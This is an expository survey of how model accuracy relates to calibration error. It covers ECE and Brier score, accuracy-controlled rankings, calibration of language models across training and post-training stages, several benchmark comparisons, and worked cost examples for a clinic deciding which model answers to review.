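A larger test set removes the inflation, but accuracy still affects ECE in another way. An overconfident model can have a lower ECE than another model merely because it makes fewer mistakes, as in the earlier example from Yang and colleagues.

Whether this is a fault in ECE depends on how ECE is used. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a model that is right more often at the same confidence has a smaller gap. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated probabilities therefore has no reason to adjust ECE for accuracy. The adjustment makes sense for comparing how well models assign low confidence to their mistakes.

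The Brier score also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer a confidence of $q$, its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, so when $q$ is below 0.5, the score improves as accuracy falls. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3 answered four-option questions in Chinese with an accuracy of 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its ECE in Chinese was the worst of any language tested, but its Brier score was nearly the best among the languages other than English. The paper advises against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is no better than chance.

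Researchers had tried to separate calibration from accuracy before. Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Brier scores of their image classifiers as a function of prediction error, then compared how far each model lay above or below it. The differences between model families were largely similar to those measured by ECE.

Pavlovic describes another measure, MacroCE, which is the average of two numbers: the mean shortfall from full confidence on right answers and the mean confidence on wrong ones. The two count equally, however many answers are right or wrong. But a model that gives every answer the same confidence always scores 0.5, whether it is perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident. MacroCE therefore mostly rewards giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

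### Three ways of matching accuracy

Yang and colleagues proposed accuracy-controlled evaluation in June 2026. It compares two models in three ways, which they call views:

- The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. On those questions the two models have the same accuracy.
- The distribution-aligned view keeps every question but gives the more accurate model's answers unequal weights, so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
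- The candidate-aligned view pools the answers of both models and has each model give its confidence in every answer in the pool.

If the more accurate model has accuracy $a_A$ and the other has $a_B$, the weights in the distribution-aligned view are

$$\frac{a_B}{a_A} \ \text{for right answers}, \qquad \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A} \ \text{for wrong answers}.$$

For example, lowering accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6 means giving each right answer a weight of 2/3 and each wrong answer a weight of 4. ECE then uses the weighted accuracy and weighted average confidence in each bin.

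They tested eight pairs of openly available language models on five sets of questions, two factual and three that require reasoning. Three pairs differed in size, and each of the other five compared the same model answering with more or less reasoning. They measured each model's confidence in three ways, including asking the model for a number and counting how often repeated answers agreed.

The earlier correlation of −0.670 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE comes from these eight pairs on the five datasets. Its 95% interval runs from −0.81 to −0.45, but the comparisons share models and questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The correlation would appear if higher accuracy lowers ECE mechanically, but also if the more accurate models were better at estimating whether their answers are correct.

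Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered 1,500 factual questions from TriviaQA and stated their confidence as a number. The smaller model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, and the larger model answered 71.7% correctly.

| Measurement | ECE, 7 billion | ECE, 72 billion | Lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 | Larger model |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | Smaller model, barely |
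| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | Smaller model |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | Larger model |

Yang and colleagues define a ranking reversal as a case where a view favours a different model from the ordinary measure. For pairs of models that differed in size, between 0% and 53% of comparisons reversed, depending on the view, the measure and the source of confidence. For pairs that differed in reasoning, the rate reached 65% in the candidate-aligned view with confidence based on repeated answers. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than ten points, but above ten points they did not become steadily more common as the difference grew.

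The ranking often depends on the view. Across both measures (ECE and the Brier score) and all three views, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed. Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how many reversals might be due to chance. Fewer than half of the reversals (122 of 265) remained in at least 95% of the samples.

Resampling measures chance variation but doesn't remove the inflation of ECE. Two of the five datasets have only about 200 questions, and with that few, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09, given ten evenly filled bins and an accuracy near 50%. The inflation would be smaller if the model used only a few levels of confidence. Unequal weights can make it worse, because a few heavily weighted answers may dominate a bin. In most comparisons the weights reduced precision only slightly, but in the most extreme case the weighted answers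 gave only as much precision as an unweighted sample 14% of their size.

### A perfectly calibrated model can lose

The distribution-aligned view has a more basic problem, which is that it can rank an overconfident model above a perfectly calibrated one. For example, model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, so it is overconfident and its ECE is 0.1. Reweighting model A's answers to match model B's accuracy of 0.6 leaves model A's confidence at 0.9, so its ECE rises to 0.3, which is higher than model B's.

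The outcome also depends on the accuracy at which the comparison takes place:

| Accuracy after reweighting both models | ECE, model A | ECE, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

Yang and colleagues always reweight the more accurate model down to the accuracy of the other. This adds weight to its mistakes without lowering its confidence in them, so it tends to look more overconfident than it is. Some reversals in favour of the less accurate model are therefore likely even when the more accurate one is better calibrated.

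Models with varying confidence have the same problem. Suppose a model is always right on the half of its answers with confidence 1, and right 80% of the time on the other half, which have confidence 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of 0.9. After reweighting to an overall accuracy of 0.6, the accuracy of the second group falls to 0.4 and ECE rises to 0.27. In general, reweighting multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every confidence level (here 1/6), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated only if it is always certain.

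Yang and colleagues state the assumption behind the weights, which is that the distribution of confidence among right answers must stay comparable when accuracy changes, and so must the distribution among wrong answers. A well-calibrated model violates this assumption. If the questions became harder and its accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.6, its confidence would have to fall too for it to stay calibrated, including on many answers that were still right.

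They justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight patients so that two treatment groups match in a trait such as age. But age is fixed before treatment begins, while calibration compares confidence with correctness, so adjusting for correctness changes the quantity being measured.

The instance-aligned view can fail in a similar way. If model A is the same as before, and model B has a confidence of 0.85, has an accuracy of 0.6, and gets wrong every question that A gets wrong, then both models are right on 60% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%. The view leaves out the other 30%, which A got right and B got wrong, and these are the questions that show B's overconfidence. On the questions that remain, both models have an accuracy of 0.857, so A's ECE is 0.043 and B's is only 0.007, although B's ECE on all the questions is 0.25.

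Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default and the instance-aligned view as a check. In 79% of cases, the two views agreed on whether the ranking reversed. But both select or weight answers by whether the answers are correct, so they can share the same error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The candidate-aligned view avoids this problem because both models judge the same answers, and a model whose confidence is calibrated over the whole pool has an ECE of zero apart from noise. However, it measures a somewhat different ability, since a model may judge its own answers well and another model's badly, or rate its own answers above better ones.

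So if the ranking reverses in the first two views, the ordinary ranking depended on the difference in accuracy. The reversal doesn't mean that the less accurate model is better calibrated, and it is not a reason to prefer that model's stated probabilities on the original task.

A narrower comparison, which needs no weights, uses only the questions that both models got wrong. The model with lower average confidence on these questions was more cautious about the shared mistakes, whatever its overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence often stayed high on these questions, while confidence based on the agreement among repeated answers was usually less extreme.

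## Accuracy and calibration in large language models

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Initial training produces a base model by minimizing log loss on next-token prediction over a large collection of text. Post-training then makes the model better at following instructions, answering questions or reasoning. These two stages usually affect calibration differently, and measured calibration also depends on how researchers obtain the model's confidence.

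### Ways to obtain a confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the largest of the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in its answer. In a related method, P(True), they show the model an answer, ask it whether the answer is correct and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

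Token probabilities work less well on open questions because one answer can have many wordings. A model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, even though they mean the same thing. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 40 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.8.

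Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This takes only one answer and works for commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities, but the stated numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that six chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers to one set of questions.

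A model can appear well calibrated when its confidence is measured one way and badly calibrated when it is measured another, especially if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once its reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the model gives the token C a very high probability, even if the reasoning is wrong. Michael and colleagues had planned to calculate ECE from token probabilities as well as stated confidence, but concluded that this effect biased the token probabilities. Confidence measured by agreement among repeated answers can instead be too low, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for mathematics answers.

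### Accuracy and calibration during initial training

Pythia is a group of eight language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at different points in training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used the checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to follow accuracy and ECE from step 256 to step 143,000 on three tasks:

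- On predicting the next token of ordinary text, both measures improved quickly at the start. ECE then stayed at a low level while accuracy kept rising.
- On predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, accuracy and calibration both improved, and training made more difference than on ordinary text.
- On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, accuracy hardly rose above guessing, but ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it increased.

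The same training run therefore produced three different relationships between prediction error and calibration error. The next-token result is what the earlier account of memorization predicts for a model that sees most of its text only once.

Calibration can improve without any gain in accuracy, as the MMLU result shows. A model that guesses among four options is well calibrated if its confidence is about 0.25. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were about as inaccurate on MMLU as smaller ones, but were less confident, and their ECE fell steadily with size.

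On next-token prediction, every Pythia model had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and size made little difference. The size comparison gave mostly similar results in four other model families, although the LLaMA models did not improve steadily. Comparing checkpoints comes closer to isolating the effect of more data than comparing finished models does, but later checkpoints have also had more weight updates.

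### Why log loss can calibrate whole answers

Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting tokens well, so it is not obvious that its confidence in the meaning of an answer should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it could be. They first show that if a model is miscalibrated, there is a simple way to reduce its log loss.

Take a group of questions on which the model gives its most likely answer a total probability of $q$ over all wordings, and suppose this answer is right with frequency $a$. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

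$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\!\left(1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}\right) - \tau a.$$

The slope of this change at $\tau = 0$ is $q - a$, the calibration gap. A slightly negative $\tau$ therefore reduces the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive $\tau$ reduces it if the model is underconfident. When $q = a$, no such adjustment reduces the loss. For example, if the confidence is 0.7 and the answer is right 60% of the time, multiplying the answer's probability by 0.64 and rescaling brings the confidence to 0.6 and lowers the log loss by 0.023 per question.

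Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that initial training finds any improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn. They support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements. If it holds, a base model can stay miscalibrated only where the adjustment is hard to learn.

How hard the adjustment is depends on how early the model can predict its own answer. The adjustment changes the probability of a whole answer, but the model has to make it token by token, starting with the first. The model therefore has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes anything. This is easy for a question about a capital city, but harder for a mathematics problem with several steps, because the final answer usually depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet.

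The argument predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict this for base models that reason first, or for models whose post-training used a loss other than log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four question sets, two mathematical and two factual. They measured confidence by how much a model's 50 answers to the same question agreed. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, but many of the others were not.

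They also tested the part of the argument about a model predicting its own answers. For base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Calibration error tended to be lowest for the models and answer styles where the add-on did best. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the overall results do.

Among base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Nearly all these models had low calibration error, which left little variation for accuracy to explain. Among mostly overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation beyond what follows from the limit that prediction error places on calibration error. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training data, because the researchers used accuracy as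 a proxy for model size, computing power and data, which developers often don't disclose.

The image classifiers of 2017 were much less well calibrated than these base models, although both are trained on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as prediction error keeps falling.

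### Uncertainty in longer text

Good calibration on short answers doesn't extend to long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the entropy of models' own writing with their log loss on human text, and found that base models become too uncertain as they write. This is probably because a model occasionally produces a rare token and then has to continue from it. Few similar passages appear in its training data, so its next predictions are less certain, and the errors accumulate.

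The study measured how the gap between entropy and log loss changes with model size in four model families, using encyclopedia articles, stories and code. For each family, it fitted a power law in which the gap is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent.

| Model families | Exponent, text | Exponent, code | Change in the code gap with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
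| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 | −37% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 | −55% |

In the newer families, ten times as many parameters reduced the gap on text by only about a quarter. The study's theory explains the difference between text and code by how often rare tokens occur. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the predicted exponent is $1/\alpha - 1$. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives −0.33. For text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero. This is because a larger training set keeps adding new rare tokens.

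These exponents can't be compared directly with results for ECE, because the gap doesn't depend on whether answers are right or wrong. They also describe the effect of model size, not the effect of training data alone. Instruction tuning reduced the entropy but increased the log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt often improves a language model's accuracy without any training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, tested how this affects calibration. They gave LLaMA-30B between zero and eight examples on four text classification tasks and four reasoning tasks, and averaged ten repetitions. The table gives the averages for the seven tasks where eight examples fit in the prompt.

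| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 0.103 |
| 1 | 71.0% | 0.169 |
| 4 | 75.9% | 0.150 |
| 8 | 76.4% | 0.143 |

The first example raised accuracy on all eight tasks and ECE on six. Further examples lowered the average ECE somewhat, but not to its starting level. On OpenBook QA, a set of elementary science questions, the first example raised accuracy from 38.6% to 56.1% and ECE from 0.036 to 0.231.

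Overconfidence can't explain every increase in ECE. On SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, one example raised accuracy to 93.0% and ECE to 0.163. This is more than twice the 7% prediction error, so the model must have given many correct answers too little confidence. With eight examples, ECE was back to 0.080.

A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, also improved on SST-2 when given new examples, reaching 95.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064 with eight. When the researchers instead filled the prompt by repeating material from one example, accuracy was only 60.7% or 82.0%, depending on what they repeated, and ECE was 0.219 or 0.111. The gains in accuracy and calibration therefore depended on varied examples, not just a longer prompt. These models date from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current models, which need examples less.

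### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests and suitable replies, and training on human preferences often follows. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measuring confidence from the token probabilities. Developers usually introduce a chat format at this stage, so they tested the tuned models with both the base models' plain prompt and the chat format. The table averages their results over the six models.

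| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper summarizes the effect of tuning as a 3.7% gain in accuracy and a 13.1% increase in ECE. Both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about 5%, while ECE roughly tripled. Accuracy and ECE both rose for all six models, and every model's Brier score got worse despite the higher accuracy.

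The paper describes ECE and the Brier score as averages over all four answer options, but its published figures are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. For example, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has an accuracy of 58% and a Brier score of 0.416 in the chat format, but an average over four options could not exceed 0.36 at that accuracy. If the figures describe the chosen answer, the average ECE rose from about a fifth of the average prediction error in base models to about four-fifths in tuned models using the chat format, and most of those tuned models were close to the highest ECE that an overconfident model can have.

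Among the six tuned models, however, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.87 between prediction error and ECE in the chat format. Across the six base models, the correlation was 0.11. Six models is a small sample, but the limit on overconfident models would produce this pattern of a near-zero correlation before tuning and a high one afterwards. A buyer comparing only tuned models could conclude that accuracy and calibration improve together, although tuning had improved accuracy and worsened calibration.

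Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also obtained the model's confidence through P(True) and stated percentages, asking it to judge each of the four options separately.

| Source of confidence | ECE, base models | ECE, tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |

Tuned models were worse calibrated than base models by every method. The rows are not fully comparable, because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that is confident in all four gets a very high ECE. Still, the method made a large difference for the base models, whose token probabilities were well calibrated but whose stated percentages were not.

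In another experiment, the researchers showed each tuned model the same answers either as its own earlier replies or as messages from the user. On average, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher when the answers appeared as the model's own, and the stated percentage was 18 points higher. ECE rose by 0.098 for P(True) and 0.179 for the stated percentage, although accuracy did not change.

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, especially when another language model had written the replies, and that later training on human feedback did little further harm. Accuracy stayed about the same. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that tuning on example replies preserved calibration fairly well, while further training on preferences between replies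 made the model significantly miscalibrated. Their theory predicts this, because tuning on example replies still uses log loss. The two studies used different models and different sources of confidence, so they don't settle the question.

### Training with a teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation is a newer form of post-training that uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets information such as a worked solution or feedback from a test. The student generates an answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

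Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this method teaches overconfidence. Each reply in their experiments ends with a stated confidence, so the student also learns to copy the teacher's confidence. The teacher has the solution, so a confidence near 100% may be justified, but the student has to answer without it. They call the resulting pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration".

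They tested two versions of the method, SDFT and SDPO, on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by ECE.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 0.587 | 49.1%, 0.486 | 80.6%, 0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7%, 0.324 | 67.6%, 0.321 | 66.2%, 0.298 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8%, 0.492 | 45.2%, 0.429 | 63.0%, 0.286 |
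| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4%, 0.367 | 67.6%, 0.304 | 68.0%, 0.314 |

In all eight comparisons, average confidence rose, as the argument predicts, but accuracy rose more, so overconfidence and ECE both fell. The paper's statement that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence is therefore true only if overconfidence means the level of confidence rather than how far it exceeds accuracy.

ECE largely followed prediction error because average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.996 both before and after training. Across the twelve results in the table and four more from a standard reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between prediction error and ECE is 0.95. The decline in ECE therefore doesn't show that the models became better at judging their answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also applied SDFT to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and average confidence stayed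 near 1 at every size.

The benefit also depended on the task. Before any distillation, Qwen3-8B answered 31.0% of the science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.587. After SDFT training on tools alone, it answered 36.7% of chemistry questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.599, so accuracy rose modestly without any improvement in calibration.

An experiment with a different training target supports the paper's explanation of where the confidence comes from. The student learned the share of its own attempts that succeeded instead of the teacher's confidence. For Olmo-3-7B on tools, this lowered ECE from 0.314 to 0.180 at almost the same accuracy (67.6%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary SDPO).

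### Models with similar accuracy

The clearest evidence that accuracy can't replace a calibration check comes from comparing models that are about equally accurate. Michael and colleagues made such a comparison with LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about life expectancy. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

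US government life tables give the actual probability that each prediction is close enough. The researchers could therefore compare stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome, which removes most of the chance variation that inflates ECE. The best possible predictions would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. These are five of the eleven models:

| Model | Average probability of success | Stated confidence | ECE |
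|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

Success rates differed by only 1.5 points, but the highest expected calibration error (ECE) was more than ten times the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were both close to the best possible accuracy and well calibrated. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups also differ in age, size and developer, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

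Difficulty changed accuracy much more than it changed confidence. When predictions had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their actual probability of success was 9.6%. When they had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect in people.

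ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test.

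| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

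Across all 15 models, the correlation between prediction error and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.79, or 0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. More accurate models were usually better calibrated, but there were large exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate, but one had twice the ECE of the other.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak. They rank by Brier score, which also includes refinement error, and its score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The difference in ECE is also too small to settle the ranking. With 200 questions and ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.08. The three most accurate models in the table could therefore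 all be close to perfectly calibrated on this test, and so could the volunteer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by experts. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which is at least as large as ECE for the same bins. The first models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

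The choice of questions contributed to these high errors. The organizers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong, much as accuracy-controlled rankings can penalize a calibrated model. This matters most for the models used in the selection and others that make similar mistakes.

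Later models improved on both measures, though not always together. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noted that the two OpenAI models had much lower calibration errors than earlier ones. In August 2025, Scale AI listed one model with 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72%, and another with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures for May 1, 2026:

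| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Prediction error and calibration error have a correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, but only about 0.10 among the four most accurate. The strong overall correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that get a third or more of the questions right and models that get very few right but are still confident, so it is little help in choosing among the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but its calibration error was 13 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's.

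Mistakes in an exam raise both measured prediction error and measured calibration error. If the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is marked confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and compared seven models on the original and revised exams. Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points, and calibration error fell by 7 to 10. On the corrected questions alone, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points and calibration error fell by 29 to 42.

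The corrections changed the models' calibration errors more than they changed the differences between those errors. Before the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracies (40.4% and 39.0%) but calibration errors of 56% and 40%. Afterwards, their accuracies were 48.2% and 46.8%, and their calibration errors still differed by 17 points.

The exam has also changed since these tests. The version released on September 17, 2026 includes further corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Corrections tend to lower the measured calibration error, while harder questions tend to raise it for overconfident models, so old and new results are comparable only if they come from the same version.

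## When a more accurate model has less useful confidence, and what corrects it

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence may be a worse guide to where they are, so gains in accuracy don't by themselves make confidence trustworthy. Accuracy is an average over all cases, but someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check needs it to be right for each group of cases. If confidence is too high on a group of unreliable answers, the user accepts them unchecked, and those errors can do more harm than the extra accuracy prevents.

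### A decision with a fixed threshold

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases and, for each one, can either accept a model's answer or send the case to a doctor, who is always right. A review costs 1 and an accepted error costs 10. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $10(1-p)$ on average, which is no more than the cost of a review when $p$ is at least 0.9. The clinic therefore accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

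Model A is 92% accurate. It gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 97% of them are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.95, but only 72% of those are right. Model B is 90.1% accurate and perfectly calibrated, with 700 answers at 0.97 and 300 at 0.74.

| Model | Accepted | Errors accepted | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| B | 700 | 21 | 300 | 510 |
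| A, recalibrated | 800 | 24 | 200 | 440 |

Model A makes 19 fewer mistakes than model B but costs the clinic 290 more. The clinic accepts A's 200 weaker answers because A assigns them high confidence, and the 56 errors among them cost 560. Reviewing those cases would have cost 200.

The last row shows model A after bin-by-bin recalibration, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured at that confidence on held-out cases. The 0.99 becomes 0.97 and the 0.95 becomes 0.72. A's answers stay the same, but the clinic now reviews the right 200 cases and A becomes the cheaper model. The example therefore supports correcting calibration before comparing models, but only weakly supports choosing the less accurate one.

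A much cruder correction, a single temperature, would reduce the cost just as much here. If the task has two classes, the temperature that minimizes A's log loss is about 1.6, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.95 and one of 0.95 to 0.86. ECE falls only from 0.062 to 0.047, but the cost drops to 440 because the threshold of 0.9 now lies between the two groups' confidences.

Miscalibration hurts the clinic only if it changes what the clinic does, which depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. Without recalibration, model B is cheaper when an error costs about 5 to 20 times as much as a review, or about 33 to 100 times as much. Model A is cheaper when the ratio is below about 5 or between about 20 and 33. Above about 100, the clinic reviews everything, so the models cost the same.

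### A fixed share of cases to review

Minderer and colleagues considered the same choice between a more accurate model and a better-calibrated one, and favored accuracy. They calculated the combined penalty for errors and abstentions across a range of relative penalties and abstention rates. Abstaining means setting the model's answer aside, for example by passing the case to a person.

The larger of two BiT models had a prediction error 8 percentage points lower than the smaller and an ECE 0.009 higher, and it had the lower cost at every cost ratio tested for abstention rates up to 70%. Pairs from the other families gave much the same result. A ResNeXt-WSL model had a prediction error 3 percentage points lower than a ViT's but an ECE 0.03 higher. It still had the lower cost in most practical settings, and the ViT had the lower cost only in a few cases with very high abstention rates.

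Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for these families and this kind of cost, a practitioner should choose the most accurate model available. They add that real costs are complex and may lead to a different answer.

Their result doesn't contradict the clinic example, because they fixed the share of cases to review instead of the confidence threshold. With a fixed share, the user reviews the least confident cases, so only the ranking of cases by confidence matters. The next table applies this rule to the clinic, using A's original confidence and choosing at random between cases with equal confidence.

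| Share reviewed | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 990 |
| 10% | 620 | 830 |
| 20% | 440 | 670 |
| 30% | 510 | 510 |
| 40% | 580 | 580 |

Model A now never does worse than model B, although its confidence is as miscalibrated as before. A clinic whose doctors have time for exactly 200 cases can use A without recalibrating it. But if the clinic can choose how many cases to review, it needs to know that A is right about only 72% of the cases in the second group. To learn that, it needs calibrated confidence or its own labelled cases.

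The differences in ECE were also small in most of these comparisons. The largest ViT, for instance, had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.062 for model A. The analysis is good evidence that accuracy matters more than small differences in calibration, but it doesn't test what happens when someone applies a fixed threshold to a badly overconfident model.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Reviewing a fixed share of answers tests how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is again the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models A and B have almost the same AUC (0.772 and 0.771), so A's advantage after recalibration comes from its accuracy.

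*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example in which the better-calibrated of two models is worse at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be right. Both models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero. The second is right only 40% of the time and has an ECE of 0.4, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the second model's 0.6 predictions never makes a mistake, but can't use the first model's confidence to avoid its errors because that confidence never changes.

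They also found a real case among 523 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small ViT trained with SAM, but a user who kept only its most confident answers could not get above 95% accuracy, however few they kept. With the ViT, accuracy exceeded 95% when the user kept the most confident half of the answers or fewer.

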